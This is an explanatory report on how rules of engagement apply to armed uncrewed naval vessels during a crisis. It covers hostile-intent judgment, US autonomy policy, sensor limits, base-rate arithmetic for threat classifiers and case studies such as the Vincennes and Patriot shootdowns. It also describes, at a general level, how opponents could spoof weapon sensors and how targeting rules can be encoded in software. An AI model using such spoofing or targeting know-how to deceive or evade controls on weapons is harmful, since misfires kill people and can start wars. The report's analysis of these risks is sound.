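# Rules of engagement for uncrewed armed vessels in a crisis

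## What are rules of engagement, and what changes when a ship has no crew?

Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its forces on when, where, against whom and how they may use force. They matter most in a crisis, a period of high tension and military activity between states before either has launched an armed attack. Rival warships then sail close to one another without a general order to fight. A captain can start a war that neither government wanted by firing too early, or lose the ship by firing too late.

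Navies have recently begun to arm uncrewed vessels, which are surface or underwater craft with nobody on board. An operator may steer the vessel from a distant ship, or onboard software may run it. Either way, nobody is on board to see whether sailors on another ship are readying a towline or a gun. This raises the questions of how a state can write rules for a vessel whose sensors give a poor picture of what a nearby crewed ship is doing, and how a crisis may escalate when the other side does not know those rules.

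### Who issues the rules

States usually keep the rules for real operations secret, but two public texts show how such rules work. The first is the unclassified part of the US standing rules of engagement of 13 June 2005, which apply to all American military operations outside US territory, from peacekeeping to war. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, reprints much of it. The 2005 edition was still in force in 2020, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has reissued it since. The second is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* by Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), a model that any country can use for training, exercises or operations. The four had served in the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces, and they wrote it because officers at international courses often arrived with national rules that they could not show one another.

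In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. Lower-level commanders can add "supplemental measures" for a region or mission, and they must notify the Secretary when they make approved rules stricter. Elsewhere, according to Cole and colleagues, national authorities approve the rules, or the governing body of an international organisation such as the United Nations approves them with its members' agreement. Some countries treat the rules as lawful commands, while others treat them as guidance.

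International and domestic law limit the force a commander may use, and a government's direction cannot authorise force that the law forbids. Within those limits, governments restrict force further for political reasons. They may rule out certain targets or weapons to influence world opinion or to keep hostilities from growing. The rules also depend on the military task, so a unit that goes abroad to train may have permission to fire only in self-defence. *Rules of Engagement* gives one purpose of the US rules that is directly relevant to a crisis: to keep American actions from forcing a potential opponent to respond in self-defence.

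The two texts differ on what a commander may do when no rule covers the case. Under the US rules, which are permissive, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless it is specifically restricted. Cole and colleagues chose the opposite default. Except in self-defence, a commander who finds no rule on a measure must assume that it is not authorised. Their handbook is therefore a menu of numbered rules, with series on warning shots, disabling fire, harassment and the use of sensors, and blanks for the drafter to fill in a range, a weapon type or a nationality. A senior commander can also retain a rule, so that subordinates need approval to use it. An experienced captain can probably work with either default, but on a vessel under software control, the default determines what happens in every case the drafters did not foresee.

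### Hostile acts, hostile intent and self-defence

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a state, its forces or those it protects. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force, which a commander must judge from behaviour and circumstances. The US definitions in *Rules of Engagement* also cover force that directly hinders the mission of US forces, and the threat of such force. Under these definitions, a boarding party that forcibly took over an uncrewed vessel could be committing a hostile act even if nobody's life was at risk. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and the assessment can take place at any level of command.

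Unit self-defence is a commander's authority to defend the unit and nearby friendly forces against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Under US rules, this is an obligation as well as a right, and limits on the mission never reduce it. When time and circumstances permit, American forces should warn the other side and let it withdraw. Their response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. Cole and colleagues' model is stricter and allows force only if peaceful alternatives have run out, do not exist or would not be enough. They also note that some states treat unit self-defence as a right but not a duty, and that some let higher command limit it. Whether this authority extends to a vessel with nobody on board is a separate legal question.

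A declared hostile force is one that a competent authority has named as hostile. American units may then engage it without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, though they may not attack people who are surrendering or who are out of action through wounds or sickness. Because the decision to fire now depends on the target's status rather than its conduct, the main task for a vessel's sensors is to identify whether a ship belongs to the declared force. In a crisis, neither government has normally made such a declaration, so each decision to fire depends on interpreting conduct, which is much harder to reduce to a sensor measurement.

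Both texts leave that judgment to people. Cole and colleagues require a reasonable belief, based on all the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent, and they divide the threat into capability and intention. They list possible signs, such as aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, closing to weapon range and illuminating a ship with radar, but warn that no checklist can settle the matter. To probe an unclear contact, a commander can call it by radio, signal with light or sound, change course to see whether it follows, switch on fire-control radar (radar that tracks a target precisely enough to aim a weapon at it) or fire warning shots. Radar illumination is therefore both a sign of hostile intent and a way to test for it, so the other ship may mistake a cautious commander's test for the last step before an attack.

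According to the US rules, the text "can never substitute for" commanders' "sound judgment", and the training advice in *Rules of Engagement* is consistent with this. Soldiers carry a summary on pocket cards, but they can't consult one during a confrontation, so units rehearse. In one exercise, role-players approach a checkpoint peacefully, then grow agitated and may eventually shoot, and the soldiers learn to recognise when behaviour has become a threat. Soldiers learn much of what the rules mean in practice through this training, not from the text.

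Without a crew, that knowledge is no longer at the scene. The written orders and the sensors remain, and a remote operator or software applies the orders. Some of the probes also become less useful. Any vessel can transmit a radio call, but a person or a program has to interpret the reply. A craft without lights, loudspeakers or non-lethal equipment has few steps between a recorded warning and a shot.

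### Remote operation, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

Under remote operation, a person elsewhere steers the vessel, studies its camera and radar pictures, chooses the target and fires. The rules can apply to this operator much as they would to a captain, except that the pictures come over a data link and may arrive late. Under supervised autonomy, software on the vessel selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can override it. Under full autonomy, the software does the same with no operator able to intervene.

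US policy classes both the supervised and unsupervised versions as autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this definition includes missile interceptors and even landmines, which have existed for decades. A weapon can therefore meet the definition without being able to assess a situation. A UN expert group has since agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the system can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from a weapon that attacks only equipment can also kill.

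A vessel may navigate autonomously, crossing an ocean and avoiding collisions by itself, while a person makes every decision about its weapons. An operator who has ten seconds to veto a shot, or who watches twenty vessels at once, may be unable to supervise effectively. If the communications link drops, a supervised vessel becomes fully autonomous unless its instructions prevent it from firing.

### What US policy requires of human judgment

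The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The policy also covers autonomous functions on armed platforms that people operate remotely. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that, with some exceptions, the directive requires senior defence officials to oversee how the department develops, tests, fields and uses autonomous weapons. It adds that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

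The directive's requirement depends heavily on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing where the vessel goes, what it may engage and for how long. This is in tension with the standing rules, which base the assessment of an imminent attack on everything US forces know at the time. A commander who set the vessel's limits three days earlier knew nothing about the ship now approaching it.

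The wording may also change soon. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, notes that the 2023 text was the first major update since 2012. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked for details of the safeguards if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has met it.

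Part of the dispute is over what counts as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If a vessel fires using data from an aircraft or another vessel, a review could then cover the whole chain instead of only the vessel that carries the weapon.

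### Armed uncrewed vessels in 2026

The United States first used armed uncrewed surface vessels in combat on 12 July 2026, when three Corsair boats made by Saronic struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*). The strike is weak evidence about how such vessels would be used in a crisis, because the target was a fixed installation and nobody had to work out what an approaching ship intended.

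In October, a medium-sized uncrewed vessel deployed with a carrier strike group for the first time, accompanying that of the USS Theodore Roosevelt. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced the deployment and invited the audience to "imagine having more guns out there". *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy would not name the model, but *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (Naval Today, 2026) identifies it as Seahawk, a three-hulled craft of 145 long tons made by Leidos. Neither report describes the vessel as armed. Leidos says Seahawk can navigate with limited human intervention, comply with the COLREGs (the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea), steer around restricted areas and switch to another communications path when its main link fails. None of these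 navigation and communication abilities involves judging another captain's intentions.

Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* that the Navy announced contracts with three firms on 29 September for 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels, at around $40 million each. Vincent notes that the Navy's plans for such vessels allow for weapons in containers as well as sensors and other electronic equipment. A container of missiles may look much like a container of electronics from outside, so a foreign captain may not know whether the vessel is armed.

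### The cutter example

In a hypothetical encounter, an armed uncrewed vessel lies almost still in disputed waters. Its controlling ship is 100 nautical miles away, far over the horizon, so their link has to pass through a relay such as a satellite or an aircraft. A foreign coast guard cutter with 60 people aboard, 6 nautical miles away, turns towards the vessel at 24 knots. The vessel hails the cutter but gets no reply.

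At 24 knots, the cutter covers the 6 nautical miles to the uncrewed vessel in 15 minutes. It is 4 miles away after five minutes and 2 after ten. The controlling ship cannot arrive in time, because even at 30 knots it would need three hours and twenty minutes. During those 15 minutes, its commander can act only through the uncrewed vessel, either over the link or under instructions loaded earlier.

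The cutter's captain may intend to inspect, seize, block, assist or attack the vessel, and the first minutes may look the same in every case. A captain who comes to help a craft that seems adrift threatens nobody. An inspection may be only a close look, or it may end in a boarding. A plan to seize the vessel by force could already meet the US definition of hostile intent, while a plan to block it raises the question of whether obstruction counts as force. Two of the signs that Cole and colleagues list are arguably present: a course that resembles an attack profile, and silence after a hail. But the captain may be silent because the radio is faulty, because he or she rejects the caller's right to ask questions in those waters, or because the vessel's empty deck suggests that there is nobody to talk to.

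If the vessel fires on a cutter that came to inspect it, as many as 60 people may die to protect a machine, and their government will have suffered the first armed attack of the crisis. If it holds its fire and the attack is real, its owners lose its weapons and a craft that may have cost around $40 million, and the other side can study the wreck.

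## How can an uncrewed vessel tell what a crewed ship is doing?

An uncrewed vessel can measure where another ship is and how it is moving, but it cannot directly measure what the captain intends. As the cutter in the example closes from 6 nautical miles, the uncrewed vessel may have a radar track, camera pictures, a view of the cutter's guns, and the cutter's identification broadcast, response to a hail and any radar emissions. Each of these can help narrow down what is happening, but a captain who means no harm could produce any of them.

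### What the sensors show

A radar track gives the cutter's position, course and speed, from which software can work out how close it will pass and when. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on checking in real time whether ships follow the COLREGs, describes a ship's path with six numbers: two for position, one for heading, two for velocity and one for speed. An approach within 10 degrees either side of the bow counts as head-on, and one from the right counts as crossing. This is enough to avoid collisions, because a ship has to keep clear of another whatever the other's purpose. But it reveals little about that purpose, because the six numbers would at first be the same whether a ship was coming to inspect or to ram.

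Cameras can also show the ship's type, its markings and the people on deck, but they show little detail at long range. In an image 4,000 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 1.5-metre machine gun seen side-on from 4 nautical miles would cover less than one pixel. A zoom lens could show the gun, but an operator or a program would have to point it at the right part of the ship, and haze, spray or darkness could still obscure the view.

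Even a clear view of a weapon can mislead, because crews also prepare weapons as a precaution. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter approached the American destroyer USS Coontz in the Persian Gulf. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, the crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship broadside so its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and neither side fired. An observer who saw only these preparations could easily have mistaken them for the start of an attack.

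Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) states that virtually all seagoing vessels carry it. However, a crew can switch it off or fake it, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of sensing and prediction methods, warns that even genuine AIS data are sparse and noisy. Aircraft transponders can also be switched off or faked. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) examined how the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. In it, Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Iranian fighters had threatened American ships in April 1988 without transmitting any code, and that an attacker could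 also transmit a misleading one.

The same investigation shows that an unanswered hail can prove little. The Vincennes called the airliner repeatedly on the military and international distress frequencies and got no reply. Two allied warships were in the same part of the Strait of Hormuz, about 75 nautical miles away. HMS Beaver recorded the calls on the international frequency, but the Italian navy said its ship, the Espero, had not heard them. Some of the calls on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airliner's crew had no reason to answer them.

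Fire-control radar is probably the most alarming of these signs, but its absence is much less informative. A cutter's gunners can aim a machine gun by eye, so the uncrewed vessel could receive only ordinary navigation radar signals before the first shot.

### What a bridge crew adds

A crew at the scene can ask questions and judge the answers. Minutes before the Vincennes fired on the airliner, its crew challenged an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft heading towards the ship from 64 miles away. The Iranian crew replied that they were on a search mission and would stay clear, and the Vincennes's crew did not fire on them. But Crowe later counted the P-3 among the reasons for suspicion, since it could have passed targeting data to an attacker. Current language models could probably conduct a radio exchange like this one, but deciding whether to believe the reply is harder.

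Crews also know the history of an area. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) expect robots to distinguish military from civilian targets more easily at sea than on land, because there are fewer potential targets and because radar and sonar separate the two types of ship fairly well. But they note that identifying an enemy warship may still depend on its past pattern of activity and its threat posture. They doubt that machines can yet match people's broad knowledge of the world and of what others are likely to do. In the cutter example, the uncrewed vessel may identify the exact ship it faces but still lack this context. Officers who had patrolled the same waters for months might know that this captain always passes close ahead of foreign ships and then turns away.

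Sailors also compare what a ship does with what a competent mariner would do. This standard is hard to code. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that COLREGs terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. Some researchers use fuzzy logic, which scores how well a ship meets a rule from 0 to 1 instead of passing or failing it. But a low score would be poor evidence of hostility. The review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor, so many crews with no hostile purpose break the rules.

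People at the scene can also misjudge what a vessel is doing. In February 2012, Italian marines were guarding the tanker Enrica Lexie about 20.5 nautical miles off the Indian state of Kerala. In daylight, they mistook the fishing boat St. Antony for a pirate vessel and shot dead two fishermen. Khurana (2016), in *A void and a challenge*, asks whether the tanker had first taken evasive action and fired warning shots. He argues that the intent of people who are not regular combatants may become clear only from how they react to questions, manoeuvres and warnings.

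### What researchers have tested

Most public research on predicting ships' behaviour is meant to prevent collisions. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* uses "maneuvering intention" to mean what a ship is about to do, such as turn, speed up, stop or begin to avoid another ship. Researchers have also used AIS data to infer where a ship is heading, but neither its heading nor its maneuvering intention is the same as hostile intent.

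*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* presents a model of a ship that follows the COLREGs, the international traffic rules for ships. Of 2,000 simulated encounters between the model and one other moving vessel, about 3–4% ended in a collision, depending on the type of ship. The collisions happened when the other vessel did not follow the rules. A coast guard captain trying to block a foreign vessel may break those rules on purpose, so the model failed in the kind of encounter that matters most in a crisis.

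Public research appears to contain no accuracy figures for software that infers *hostile* intent at sea. Navies have good reason to keep such tests secret. A more basic difficulty is that real attacks on warships are so rare that engineers have few examples to train or test a classifier on.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the uncrewed vessel's software sounds an alarm when it classifies an approach as an attack. In this invented example, the software detects 95% of attacks but also classifies 2% of harmless ships as hostile, and 1 approach in 500 is an attack in ordinary times.

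Out of 10,000 approaches, 20 are then attacks, and the alarm sounds for 19 of them. It also sounds for about 200 of the 9,980 harmless approaches. So when the cutter sets off the alarm, the chance that it is attacking is 19 in 219, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of approaches that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm means an attack is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Statisticians call *p* the prior because it is the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the evidence from the encounter.

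| Invented case, per 10,000 approaches | Attacks | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 20 | 19 | about 200 | 9% |
| Crisis | 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| Crisis in which harmless ships also act aggressively | 500 | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |

If a crisis raises the rate of attacks to 1 in 20, an alarm from the same software means an attack 71% of the time. But a crisis is also likely to change how harmless ships behave. Their captains may sail closer, ignore hails and send crews to the guns. If the software then raises false alarms for 20% of harmless ships, an alarm means an attack only 20% of the time, even though attacks are still 25 times as common as in ordinary times. In both crisis cases the software also misses 5% of attacks, so the lack of an alarm does not rule one out.

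Somebody has to choose the prior, the assumed share of approaches that are attacks, because it cannot be inferred from the cutter's behaviour. If a navy sets it to 1 in 20 while the true rate is still 1 in 500, the software will report a 71% probability of attack after an alarm, when the correct figure is 9%. The training data may also set the prior implicitly. Because real attacks are scarce, engineers might train a classifier on examples of which half are attacks. Unless they correct for this, the classifier will in effect use a prior of one half and report a probability of about 98% after an alarm. Somebody must also decide how high the probability has to be before the vessel may fire.

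More evidence would help if it were independent. Two independent alarms of the same quality would raise the ordinary-times figure from 9% to about 82%. But the cutter's course, closing speed and predicted closest approach all come from one radar track, so software that counted them as three separate signs of attack would greatly overestimate the likelihood of one.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

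During the war between Iran and Iraq, the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf misjudged aircraft within 14 months of each other, even though both ships had working radars. The crew of the frigate USS Stark treated an attacking aircraft as harmless, and the Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for an attacker.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the Stark's crew knew for about an hour that an Iraqi Mirage fighter was approaching. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and American radar operators did not class them as hostile. At 9:02 p.m. the Mirage's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked to send the standard warning, and the officer in charge replied, "No, wait." At 9:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, but nobody in the combat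 information centre noticed. The pilot fired one Exocet missile at 9:07 and another at about 9:08, just as the Stark made its first radio call. The attack killed 37 sailors. One operator had silenced the audible missile alarm because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him.

The crew's low estimate of the danger had some basis, because neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship before. But the 330 missions had hit 40 ships, or about one for every eight missions. That rate was the better guide to the risk if Iraqi pilots could not tell an American frigate from a legitimate target, and this pilot apparently could not. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he believed the ship was inside a war zone where Iraq considered any vessel hostile, while American tracking data put it 10 to 15 nautical miles outside.

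The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed serious failures of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his conclusion that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended it before it took the first hit. The United States then revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf and stressed to commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

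On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. A crew member entered the new contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator then read a military transponder code and reported an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from a different aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the receiver's range set to the airfield. The ship's main system recorded only a type of code that airliners also transmit.

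Will Rogers, captain of the USS Vincennes, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because his ship had detected no matching radar emissions. As it came closer, several crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's data tapes show it climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles struck. All 290 people on board died. One officer on the Vincennes had called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two men had judged that the aircraft was an Iranian flight carrying Hajj pilgrims to Mecca, but their tactical officer did not recall hearing them say so.

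A medical team that examined the crew's testimony suggested that fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment" could explain the error: once people expect an attack, they may reject data that do not fit. In the US Department of Defense report, General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted this. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He judged the decision to fire reasonable in the circumstances and held Iran principally responsible, partly for letting an airliner take off into a gunfight. If Crowe was right about the label, the assumption the crew made before most of the evidence arrived affected the outcome more than any sensor reading.

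### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American land-based air-defence system with an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units had faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had misclassified only one flight in a thousand, it would have produced 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones. The actual error rate must have been much lower, but Patriot still shot down two friendly aircraft.

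Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it descended towards its base. Its electronic identification system had probably lost power without warning the crew, so it did not identify the aircraft as friendly. The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. An uncrewed vessel that had lost its link would be in a similar position. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

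The second shootdown happened even though commanders had added a human check. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* how commanders kept the launchers on standby after the first accident so that they could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18.

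The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, since people are poor at staying alert for long periods and at keeping track of the overall situation while a machine does most of the work. People may also defer to a computer because they assume it is more objective than they are, or because they fear overruling it and being wrong. Leys (2020) discusses this tendency, known as automation bias, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, and points out that a missile battery near a disputed border could start a war if it misidentified a rival's routine patrol as an attack.

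### Deceiving the sensors

So far the false alarms have been accidents, but an opponent may also want to cause them. Leys uses "spoofing" and "behavioral hacking" for feeding a weapon misleading information so that it does something its owner would not want. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and dives into them. An opponent could place a radar on the roof of a school and let the drone strike it. In a crisis at sea, a government that wanted to look like the victim, or a third party that wanted a war, could try to make a harmless ship appear hostile and provoke the first shot.

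Deception can also make an attacker look ordinary. A crew might hide weapons, broadcast a false identity or copy the movements of a fishing boat. Jamming, which drowns out a signal instead of imitating one, can leave the uncrewed vessel with less evidence and a weaker link to its operator. People fall for such tricks too, and Crowe noted that an attacking aircraft might use a civilian air corridor to look ordinary. But copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so an opponent who finds a reliable trick against one vessel may be able to use it against every vessel of that type.

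This undermines the calculation for the cutter, because the invented rates of 95% and 2% describe performance over a normal mix of ships, while an opponent can pick the cases in which the classifier fails. Checking one sensor against another makes deception harder, particularly if they work in different ways. For example, a ship can easily broadcast a false position, but the broadcast will not move its radar echo. But no such comparison can reveal a false purpose when the ship's identity, position and movements are all genuine.

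### Could a machine do better?

The record of crewed ships gives some support to the view that machines would do better. The Vincennes's sensors correctly measured the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. A program that read the altitude directly would not have made that mistake, whatever it had predicted the aircraft would do. A simple program could also have detected the turn towards the Stark at 9:05 p.m. Software can monitor every direction at once without getting tired or frightened.

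People still make such errors with much newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American jets for missiles and shot one down. Task & Purpose reports that Navy investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the shootdown came only seven days after the strike group entered the Red Sea, while the crew was facing a real attack by drones and missiles. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026 through what the military called "incorrect targeting".

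However, accurate measurement solves only part of the problem. Crowe noted that the Vincennes's combat system was never meant to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, which was left to human judgment. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Newer software may be much better at this, but no public research has tested how well it recognizes hostile intent at sea.

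The stronger argument for an uncrewed vessel is that it can risk waiting before it fires, because it has no crew to protect. The captain of the Vincennes, by contrast, had to weigh the lives of his crew. The laws of war require fighters to take all feasible precautions against attacking the wrong target, and what is feasible depends partly on the risk to the fighters themselves. Sparrow and Lucas therefore argue on moral grounds that commanders can reasonably demand more precautions when nobody is on board. Waiting can also improve the evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

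By the time the cutter is 1 nautical mile away, the uncrewed vessel may likewise be able to distinguish intentions that looked identical at the start. A captain who plans to put a boarding party on the vessel or offer it a tow has to slow down, while one who plans to ram it does not. At that distance, a camera can resolve details a quarter of the size it could at 4 miles, and a cutter travelling at 24 knots is still two and a half minutes away. Waiting works less well against a ship that can fire from a distance, since that ship may never need to come close. If the uncrewed vessel is guarding a crewed ship, waiting may also put that ship's sailors at risk.

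## How could rules of engagement be written into software?

Warships have applied some rules of engagement automatically for decades, mostly against missiles. An uncrewed vessel facing a crewed ship would need rules for a much less distinctive target. Engineers could write these rules in four ways: as fixed limits on where and what a weapon may attack, as formal logic, as fixed rules that act on the output of a trained classifier, or as a written order that a language model reads.

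### Aegis and Phalanx

Many American warships use the Aegis combat system, as the Vincennes did in 1988. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes the system as automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Officers control the automation through "doctrine", which here means instructions to the computer. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. military specification, describes operators entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions.

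In effect, a doctrine statement is an if-then rule. In a hypothetical example, if an unidentified object is flying towards the ship faster than 500 knots, below 500 feet and within 15 nautical miles, the system fires two missiles at it. Rules of engagement can be direct inputs to such software. Engineers who specified the control program for one set of short-range ship missiles listed the rules of engagement among the inputs that would determine which weapon the program chose and how many rounds it fired.

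Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that fires at threats other defences have missed. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it is the only close-in weapon in service that can search for, evaluate, track and engage a target and then assess the result by itself. It does all this in automatic mode, while in manual mode it identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. The current version has an added camera-like sensor for use against small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Although the Navy built the gun for automatic fire, it kept an operator in the loop for use against boats.

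Missiles suit automatic rules because very few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship. There is also little time for anything else, since a missile flying at 600 knots that comes over the horizon 12 nautical miles away arrives in 72 seconds. A missile also has nobody on board. The cutter in the example takes 15 minutes to arrive and has 60 people aboard. Many harmless ships can also travel at 24 knots, so an if-then rule based on speed and course could barely distinguish the cutter from them.

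Mistakes happen even in the easier case, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. The rules also depend on labels that people enter, such as the "assumed enemy" label the Vincennes's crew gave the airliner.

### Limits on place, time and target

In the oldest method, a commander decides before launch what area a weapon may search, how long it may search, and which types of target it may attack. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored library of target signatures and attacks only if it finds a match within those limits, without judging the target's conduct. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), by a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes several American examples.

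CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a homing torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, no civilian objects operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the early 1980s had a harder task, because if it found no ship at the target's expected position, it searched the area the target could have reached since launch.

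The Pentagon went further with LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, particularly over larger areas and longer missions. Longer missions do increase the risk. If 40 harmless ships a day cross the area and the library wrongly matches one in 1,000, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.12 over three days and 1.2 over 30 days. An uncrewed vessel may patrol for months.

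This method ignores what the cutter is doing. The uncrewed vessel never fires on the cutter if its class is not in the library, even if the cutter is shooting, and may fire on it if its class is listed, even if it has come to help. Target libraries therefore suit a war against a declared hostile force much better than a crisis. Limits on place and time remain useful in a crisis because they can keep an armed vessel away from a ferry route, whatever its other rules.

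### Permitted, forbidden and required

Formal logic can extend the rules to cover conduct. Deontic logic, the branch that deals with duties, sorts actions into required, forbidden and permitted. In its simplest form, an action is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. That matches the permissive American default. The stricter default of Cole and colleagues also needs a list of expressly authorised actions.

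The best-known design of this kind is the "ethical governor" developed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that he wanted to hold robots to the same laws of war and rules of engagement as soldiers, and that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use his system.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It works as follows:

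1. It turns sensor data into true-or-false statements, such as "target identified" or "target near a cultural landmark". A target counts as identified only if the sensor software's certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks every active prohibition. If any applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether at least one active rule *requires* force. If none does, it also blocks the attack.
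4. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least collateral damage. If the damage is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if none is left, it does not fire.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule applied. The law-of-war prohibitions stay in permanent memory and can be changed only with two people's permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are kept separately, in temporary memory.

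Arkin's team built a prototype in a robot simulator. The design assumes that a robot can identify targets accurately and report its own uncertainty, which is difficult when a cutter is approaching. If the sensor software wrongly outputs "cutter is attacking", the governor can apply its rules correctly and still allow the shot.

The governor also has no natural way to represent permission. Its rules either forbid force or require it, while many rules of engagement only allow it and leave the choice to the commander. To address this, Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed that the weapon carry out attacks from a pre-approved list, refuse forbidden ones, and refer all others to a human operator.

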